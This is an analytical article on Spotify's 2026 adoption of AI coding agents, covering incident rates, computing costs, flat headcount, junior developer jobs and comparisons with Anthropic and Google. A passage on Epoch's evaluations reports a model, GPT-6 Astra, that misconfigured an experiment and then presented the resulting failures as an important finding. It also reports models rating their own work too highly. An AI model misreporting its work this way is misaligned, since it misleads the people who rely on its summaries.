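Spotify could settle much of this with its own records, because it already tracks all its pull requests. For each month since at least 2024, it would need to count the incidents that followed a faulty change and divide them by the number of merged changes. Suppose it used to merge 10,000 changes a month, of which 10 caused an incident, and now merges 21,000, of which 21 do. Singer would be right that the code had not become worse, but listeners would have more than twice as many incidents. To keep incidents at 10 a month, Spotify would have to cut the failure rate per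 change by more than half.

The company should also compare how often changes made with and without AI cause incidents. AI has a part in most changes, so it would be expected to appear in most of the faulty ones even if it made them no riskier. If, for example, 85 per cent of the changes that caused incidents were AI-assisted, compared with 73 per cent of all changes, an AI-assisted change would be about twice as likely to cause an incident as one made without AI (0.85/0.73 divided by 0.15/0.27). Spotify would have to compare changes of similar size and difficulty, because engineers may give agents either the dull, safe jobs or the large, risky ones.

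It would also need to record how long each failure lasted and how many people it affected. Twenty incidents that engineers reverse within five minutes may bother listeners less than one that lasts an afternoon, and agents can help with the repairs, as Singer says they did after the podcast failures. The same tools could be causing more failures and shortening them. Spotify has apparently published neither the failure rate nor the recovery times. Without those figures, it seems most likely that the faster pace did some harm, mainly by putting more changes through checks built for fewer. The failures Spotify has explained were caused at least as much by insufficient capacity and missing alarms as by the faster pace, and they give no good reason to think that AI wrote worse code than Spotify's engineers would have.

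## What has it meant for Spotify's costs and jobs?

A coding agent costs money every time it runs, because AI companies charge by the token and an agent may read thousands of lines of code before changing any. Spotify apparently hasn't published what it pays Anthropic, but its 2026 accounts show that its spending on computing is rising fast while its workforce has hardly grown. Söderström has told investors that the two are linked.

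He did so on 28 April, when analysts pressed him about costs after the first-quarter results. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify Co-CEOs outline AI ambitions and more on Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) quotes him saying that Spotify had "slightly decreased our headcount" but was "spending more compute per employee", because it saw a "tremendous return in terms of productivity". He compared the moment to the arrival of the iPhone and the App Store, when Spotify acted while some other companies waited.

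Spotify had 7,258 employees at the end of March. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a shareholder presentation dated 4 August, reports 7,302 full-time employees at the end of June, 44 more than in March. The small decrease didn't continue, and headcount was closer to flat than shrinking over the first half of the year.

### What the accounts show

Operating expenses are what Spotify spends on research and development, marketing and administration. They exclude the cost of revenue, which is mostly royalties.

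| Quarter of 2026 | Operating expenses | Change from 2025 | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | €780 million | −5% | +17%, without currency movements and social charges |
| April–June | €941 million | +3% | +19%, without currency movements and social charges |
| July–September | €967 million | +26% | +24%, without currency movements |

In the first two quarters, a fall in social charges hid most of the increase in Spotify's operating expenses. Social charges are payroll taxes, and in some countries part of them depends on the value of the shares Spotify gives its staff, so they fall when the share price does. Spotify recorded €115 million of these charges in the second quarter of 2025 and €1 million a year later. Without them, operating expenses rose from €799 million to €940 million, or nearly 18 per cent. Exchange rates account for the rest of the 19 per cent increase.

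The third-quarter total of €967 million comes from *Spotify 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 5.18 亿欧元* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese site DoNews. It is consistent with Spotify's August presentation, which gives €769 million for the same quarter of 2025. The increase is 26 per cent.

In all three quarters, Spotify attributed the increase mainly to spending on marketing, cloud and AI. It called these investments temporary in August, and *Spotify wächst, kommt aber unterm Strich nicht ans Vorjahr heran* (Schlinger, 2026) reported the same explanation in October. Christian Luiga, the chief financial officer, told analysts in August that marketing and AI would add about €200 million to operating expenses over the full year. He expected the growth to slow in the fourth quarter, according to Euronext's *Spotify forecasts third quarter profit below estimates*.

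It isn't clear what Luiga was comparing the €200 million with, but he probably meant €200 million on top of the growth in spending Spotify would have had anyway. In the first half of the year, Spotify spent €68 million more on marketing campaigns than in 2025 and €76 million more on technology for research and development. Those two increases add up to €144 million, so if he meant the total increase over 2025, only €56 million was left for the second half. But total operating expenses rose by €198 million in the third quarter alone.

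So far, Spotify can easily afford these costs. Its third-quarter revenue rose 16 per cent to €4.97 billion. Operating expenses grew faster, but the money left after royalties and other costs of revenue grew by about €290 million, so operating profit still rose 15 per cent to €672 million.

Net profit fell 42 per cent. Earnings were €2.48 a share, below the €2.84 Wall Street had expected (Cobb, 2026, *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%*). 杨 attributes the fall in net profit mainly to unusually high financial income a year earlier and to higher taxes, which suggests that AI was not the main cause.

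### Why nobody can read off the price of AI coding

Spotify most likely counts the cost of its engineers' tools as research and development. In its first-quarter filing to the US financial regulator, Spotify (2026) reported that technology costs within research and development had risen by €27 million from a year earlier, mainly because of cloud and AI. Spotify's *Q2 2026 6K Filing* (2026) gives an increase of €49 million for the second quarter, with the same explanation.

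Research and development costs fell by €60 million over the six months because the social charges included in them fell by €144 million. Technology costs rose by €76 million, while everything else, including salaries, rose by only €8 million. The underlying increase in pay was probably somewhat larger, because the weak dollar lowered the euro value of American salaries and Spotify began counting its co-chief executives' pay under administration in January. Even so, nearly all the extra money in the engineering budget went on computing, much as Söderström had described in April.

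But that €76 million includes ordinary cloud services, which engineers need to build and test software whether or not an agent wrote it. It probably also includes the training of Spotify's own AI models. Söderström said in April that the company was "training rather large models in-house" and that it paid for this before the products using those models earned anything.

The main one is what Spotify calls its taste model, which predicts what people will want to hear. Norström told investors in August that it learns from 3.4 trillion events a day and that Spotify had been investing in AI-driven personalisation for more than seven years, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Spotify Technology SA Earnings Call* (2026). A model of that size could easily cost more than the coding agents, but Spotify doesn't report the two costs separately.

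AI features for listeners also add to Spotify's costs. By late April, 94 million subscribers were using its AI DJ, which picks songs and talks between them. Spotify counts some cloud and AI costs in its cost of revenue, as part of delivering the service, and the rest in research and development. Delivery costs rose by about €33 million in the first half of 2026, but Spotify again didn't disclose in its filing how much of the increase came from AI.

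The figures do allow a rough upper limit on spending on coding agents. If all €76 million of the extra technology spending went on them, that would be about €26,000 for each of some 2,900 engineers over six months, or €52,000 a year. Assuming an engineer costs Spotify €200,000 a year in pay, taxes and office space, each would have to get 26 per cent more done for the agents to be as good a use of the money as hiring. That is close to the 24 per cent more pull requests that Murphy-Hill and colleagues found among Microsoft's adopters.

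Cloud services and model training took part of the money, so the agents probably have to achieve much less than that to pay for themselves. But the estimate covers only the increase since 2025 and leaves out whatever Spotify was already spending on AI tools. The increase was also almost twice as large in the second quarter as in the first. If it keeps growing like that, an annual figure based on the first half will soon be too low.

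### How Spotify limits usage

Söderström told analysts in April that Spotify was "very diligent and very disciplined about those investments". Music Business Worldwide quotes no budget or limit per engineer from his answer. Mazmanov, the product manager who uses Claude Code, published advice in September on how to use fewer tokens. The post suggests that employees have considerable freedom over how much they use.

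Spotify limits its listeners' use of AI more tightly than its engineers'. In the spring it introduced Personal Podcasts, which lets people generate audio episodes with AI. Premium subscribers receive a set number of credits each month and have to pay for more. Spotify could ration its engineers' use the same way, but if an engineer ran out of credits halfway through a migration, the lost time might cost more than the company saved on tokens.

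Some of Spotify's technical choices also save money, although the company usually gives other reasons for them. Scripts use no tokens, and Honk's verifiers return short error messages, so the agent has less to read. Spotify can switch to another supplier if Anthropic raises its prices.

Spotify presents it as a success that more than 99 per cent of its engineers use AI coding tools every week. This gives engineers a reason to use an agent even for a job that would be quicker by hand. A better figure to publicise would be the cost per merged pull request, including the cost of sessions that produced no merged code. Spotify should be able to calculate this from records it already has.

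### Two ways to read a flat headcount

Spotify's merged code changes more than doubled by the autumn, while its workforce barely changed in the first half of the year. Söderström presents this as the same people getting more done. One could equally say that Spotify has stopped creating jobs it would once have needed. Both descriptions can be true, and which matters more to someone depends largely on whether they already work at Spotify.

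If Spotify would normally have increased its number of engineers by 5 per cent in 2026, but decided that agents made this unnecessary, about 145 people would have missed out on a job. They wouldn't appear in any count of layoffs, and most would never know that the jobs might have existed.

Spotify was already trying to do more with fewer people before its agents worked well. It cut about 17 per cent of its staff in December 2023. Its profit jumped in the third quarter of 2025, before Opus 4.5 came out, and Schlinger recalls that the company gave lower personnel costs as one of the reasons. Spotify might well have kept its headcount flat in 2026 without AI, in which case agents explain how it coped with so few new people but not why it hired so few.

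The total headcount is also a poor measure of engineering jobs, because engineers make up only about 40 per cent of it. If Spotify had hired 150 advertising salespeople and not replaced 150 engineers who left, the total would be the same. The company says in both filings that it expects engineers to remain "a significant portion" of its employees for the foreseeable future, but that phrase would fit 40 per cent and arguably 25 per cent as well.

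It is very unlikely that Spotify had a large round of layoffs in the first half of 2026. It would have paid severance, which it doesn't list among the main changes in its expenses. Its headcount would also have fallen unless it had hired as many people as it laid off. Small cuts in particular teams are still possible.

Vacancies and the number of junior recruits would be more informative than layoffs, but the headcount doesn't show either. There is some reason to worry about junior engineers in particular, because Spotify built Honk to do small bug fixes, library upgrades and other repetitive changes that beginners traditionally do. But agents can also help people find their way around unfamiliar code, as they did for Gustavsson. New recruits could gain even more from this than he did, because they have to learn all of Spotify's code.

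Revenue per employee is a poor measure of whether Spotify's staff have become more productive. It was about €654,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and has certainly risen, since revenue grew 14 per cent in a year. But Spotify had 9 per cent more subscribers and charged them more, and it would collect that money even if its engineers had written no more software than the year before. Price increases added €0.49 to the average monthly payment of €4.89.

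### Will Spotify need fewer programmers?

TechSpot predicted in February that Spotify would probably need fewer coders at some point, since AI was generating so much of the code. It linked the story to a warning that week from Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that AI would replace most white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months. Söderström had told investors that companies would produce "massively more software".

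The two predictions can both be true, because one is about the number of programmers and the other is about the amount of software. Suppose agents double what each engineer can build, and Spotify decides to build one and a half times as much. It would then need three-quarters as many engineers, about 2,175 instead of 2,900, and both predictions would have come true. Spotify would keep all its engineers only if the amount of software it wanted grew as fast as their productivity.

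If today's more modest gains mean that an engineer gets 24 per cent more done, Spotify needs about 2,340 engineers to produce the same amount of software as before, or 560 fewer. But if Gustavsson is right that Spotify has a surplus of ideas, the company has enough work to keep those 560 engineers busy for some time.

Söderström's own forecast is a reason to doubt that this will last. He expects consumers' tolerance for change to eventually limit how much Spotify can change its product. Agents may keep improving after that, which could leave Spotify with more engineers than this work requires. It could move them to reliability, new products or the tools it sells to other companies, but it could also decide that it doesn't need them.

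Spotify could meet its financial targets and still hire a lot more engineers, or spend the money on computing instead. Norström repeated in August that by 2030 the company wants revenue to grow by a mid-teens percentage a year, a gross margin of 35–40 per cent and an operating margin above 20 per cent. The difference between those margins leaves at most 15–20 per cent of revenue for operating expenses. If revenue grows 15 per cent a year from €17 billion in 2025, that share would be roughly €5–7 billion in 2030, compared with operating expenses of €3.3 billion in 2025.

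### What has happened to young programmers elsewhere

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, that cover millions of workers. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then followed employment in each age group from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

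Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent between late 2022 and July 2025. Older developers did much better. Across all the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, after accounting for anything that affected a whole firm at once, such as a bad year for sales. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, much as Söderström's senior engineers do.

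In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), the same economists reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was destroying jobs across the economy. The two percentages may not be directly comparable, but the gap has evidently not closed.

AI is a plausible cause, though the software industry had other troubles in the same years. Companies had hired too many developers during the pandemic, and then rising interest rates made it more expensive to fund products that would earn money only years later. A US tax change in 2022 also made companies spread their deductions for software development over several years. Comparing workers within the same firm removes the effect of troubles that hit everyone there equally, but it can't fully remove the effect of those that make a firm cut back on software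 in particular. Beginners are usually the first to suffer when a firm stops hiring.

The early decline in young developers' employment also wasn't caused by engineers handing whole tasks to Claude Code. It began three years before Söderström's threshold, when the available tools could do little more than finish a line or answer a question. Better agents could have worsened the decline since then, but a gap measured from 2022 doesn't show how much of it they caused.

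Spotify's flat headcount fits the American data, in which experienced people keep their jobs and fewer beginners are hired. It would also fit if Spotify hired as many graduates as ever while older staff left. I expect the first, because a company that holds its headcount steady has fewer openings, and beginners have the least to offer an employer that already has agents for simple work.

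## Do other software companies report the same change?

Twelve days before Söderström's remark, Fortune (2026) reported a stronger one from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had written on X that AI had produced all of his code for more than two months, and that "I don't even make small edits by hand". Söderström never said whether his engineers had also stopped making small edits by hand. Cherny also said he had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that.

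Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November, two months before Cherny's post, so his dates fit Söderström's. He was also describing a product he runs. Even in a ten-hour day, 27 pull requests leave about 22 minutes for each, including the time to explain the task and check the result. Most of them must have been small, or he checked them quickly.

Cherny added that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of the company. But in May 2026, four months after his post, Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code at more than 80 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cherny probably described his own work accurately but overstated AI's share of his colleagues' code. Söderström avoided that mistake by speaking only of his most senior engineers.

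### Anthropic's different totals

People had already disagreed about Anthropic's figures in 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90 per cent of the company's code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the share of merged lines at about 50 per cent, though a minority of teams had a much higher share. The total was probably closer to 90 per cent if one also counted useful code that was never merged, such as single-use scripts.

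A smaller version of the same gap appears in Anthropic's report of June 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* puts Claude's share at more than 80 per cent for production code and more than 90 per cent with scripts and experiments included. The second figure is an estimate by Anthropic's leaders. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude's share of production code was in the low single digits. Cherny was not the only employee who had stopped writing code, as the report also quotes one who had last written any about five months earlier.

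The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code contributions in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The share has risen since May if "contributions" means merged code, but if it includes scripts, Anthropic had already passed 90 per cent by June and the new figure shows no clear increase. Companies can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so this figure probably had more scrutiny than Cherny's post.

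Anthropic also reported that it produced over 45 times as much code per engineer per day in the third quarter as in 2024. For the second quarter, it had said that the typical engineer merged eight times as much. Output may have grown that much in three months, but a few engineers could also have raised the average. For example, if nine engineers write eight times as much as before and a tenth, who runs a large team of agents, writes 378 times as much, the average is 45 times.

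Neither multiple measures how much more Anthropic gets done. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives a much lower figure for the work as a whole, an August estimate that Anthropic based on ratings by its own models. If the estimate is roughly right, people still led about three-quarters of Anthropic's research and development, even though they wrote very little of its code.

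### Google's half, then three-quarters

Google is the best comparison for February, because its parent company, Alphabet, gave investors a figure that month. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said that coding agents wrote about 50 per cent of its code and that its engineers reviewed it. Computer Weekly also quoted her as saying that this let engineers do more "with the current footprint", and took the remark as a sign that Alphabet did not need more developers. In April, Söderström made a similar argument about Spotify's headcount.

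By late April, AI was generating 75 per cent of Google's new code. In Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calls the work "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents. Google's engineers still review the code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. They mostly use Google's own Gemini models, so the change that winter and spring did not depend on Claude alone.

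By Google's earlier figures, AI wrote 25 per cent of its new code in October 2024 and 50 per cent in autumn 2025. The figures don't all describe the same way of working, because in 2024 most AI help was still autocomplete, and a programmer who accepts suggestions all day is still writing code. The percentage can therefore rise without showing that the job has changed, or make a gradual change look sudden. Semafor considers some of Pichai's claims about speed almost impossible to check, such as the claim that a code migration went six times faster than a year earlier.

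Meta was aiming for a similar share by the middle of 2026, but that was a target.

| Who said it | What they counted | AI's share | Did people review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherny, Anthropic, January 2026 | His own code | 100% | Not specified |
| Ashkenazi, Alphabet, February 2026 | Code written by agents | About 50% | Yes |
| Söderström, Spotify, February 2026 | Code of his "most senior engineers" | All of it, by implication | They "supervise" it |
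| Pichai, Google, April 2026 | New code | 75% | Yes |
| Gustavsson, Spotify, probably May 2026 | Pull requests with some help from AI | 73% | Usually, but Spotify approves some automatically |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Merged code | Over 80% | Claude reviews every change; human review not specified |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Code contributions | Over 90% | Not specified |

Google's 75 per cent and Anthropic's 80 per cent are the closest to a fair comparison, since both are shares of code and only a month apart, though Google may count code that its engineers never merged. Spotify's 73 per cent is close to Google's figure, but it is a share of pull requests, not of code. Cherny's and Söderström's statements are about individuals, so they can be compared only with each other.

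The share of code written by AI also depends on how wordy that code is. If people and agents each build half of a company's new features, but the agents use three times as many lines, AI writes 75 per cent of the new code while doing half of the work.

Google and Anthropic both sell AI models, so reporting that AI writes a high percentage of their code is good advertising for them. Spotify doesn't sell models, which makes its experience more relevant to an ordinary company, though it does sell Honk, its AI coding tool.

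### What developers elsewhere were doing

Surveys are a better guide to ordinary companies. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys developers every year, and more than 49,000 took part in 2025. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that more developers were using AI tools but fewer trusted the results. Only 14 per cent used AI agents at work every day.

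Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports from a later survey that the figure had risen to 37 per cent by April 2026, two months after Söderström's remark. It was 40 per cent among developers and 52 per cent among architects, who design software systems and tend to be experienced. This supports Söderström's point that the most senior people changed first. They have the most to gain, since they already know what they want built and can spot a bad design quickly.

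But 60 per cent of developers were not using an agent every day in April. Some of them may not program every day either, but most are very unlikely to have handed over all their coding to one. Using an agent every day also doesn't mean that a developer has stopped writing code by hand.

Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample. Our World in Data, which republishes figures from the annual survey, points out that frequent users of the website are more likely to see the survey. People who now ask an agent all their questions have less reason to visit, so Stack Overflow's figures may well understate how far the change has gone. The April survey was also separate from the annual one, and its respondents may have differed in other ways.

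Not all experienced developers were enthusiastic about AI. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted*, published in March 2026, reports that they still turned to technical documentation first when learning something. Only 1 per cent of respondents relied on AI alone. Lack of trust was the main barrier to learning with AI, cited by 47 per cent of weekly users and 38 per cent of daily users. Using AI more may build trust, or people who trust it may use it more.

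Coding agents have also become more common in public code. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, more than doubled between late 2025 and spring 2026. The figure doesn't measure how much of the code the agents wrote. Anthropic also found that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

This evidence makes Söderström's claim quite believable for February 2026. The tools were good enough for Cherny to work that way, agents already wrote about half of Google's code, and experienced people were adopting them faster than others. A few dozen senior engineers at Spotify could easily have stopped typing code by then, but they would have had to read the agents' code carefully. Anthropic later acknowledged that Claude's code in late 2025 was harder to read and maintain than its engineers' own,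 and judged the two roughly equal only by June.

### What the models still get wrong

In the month of Söderström's remark, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested whether AI agents could do three tasks that people at Epoch had done. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get the agents to complete it alone, and they failed all three. Ho writes in *How close is AI to taking my job?* that he expected the tasks to be hard for the agents because he chose work that needed long-term planning, creativity and taste. Söderström's engineers were still supplying those things, so Ho's result and Spotify's claim can both be right.

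Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October, with six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a colleague had submitted it.

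The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, which is encouraging for Spotify. But when GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Anyone who read only its summary would have believed it. An experienced researcher would have found the result suspicious and checked the settings.

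In November, Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six reached the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company that chose its agent from such an index could end up with a much worse one. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch on 206 tasks from 11 fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but the paper describes it as bad at software engineering.

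Hong also found that models rated their own output above better work by people. This matters for Spotify, which wants to approve more pull requests without a human reviewer, because a model that reviews its own change may approve it too easily. A separate automatic reviewer can still help. Anthropic ran one on its old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures. Existing checks had missed those bugs, so the result supports adding an automatic reviewer, but it gives little support for removing human reviewers.

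Agents do even worse when the task is to come up with something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to devise a method of training AI models as good as a recently published one, without showing them the paper. The agents' best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the published method's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments.

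Most of an engineer's work at Spotify is more routine than that, and AI models are becoming more capable. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more freelance projects to a professional standard than earlier ones. But for now, an engineer who supervises agents must recognise plausible wrong answers, which takes much of the same knowledge as writing the code.

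### Was Spotify early?

Cherny reported in January, before Spotify and in more detail, that engineers had stopped writing code, but he works for the company that makes the tool. Among companies that only buy their models, Spotify was probably at least several months early, given how few developers were using agents every day in April.

Spotify's adoption rate looks more unusual than its remark about its best engineers. By May, almost all its engineers were using some AI coding tool every week. At Microsoft that spring, Murphy-Hill and colleagues could still find enough engineers who had used neither Claude Code nor Copilot CLI to form a comparison group. The two cases don't cover the same tools, but Spotify's uniform code probably made agents easier to adopt.

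Spotify does not stand out for how much of its code AI writes. AI wrote at most 73 per cent of the code Spotify counted, unless the AI-assisted pull requests were larger than the others. That would put Spotify slightly behind Google in the spring of 2026 and further behind Anthropic.
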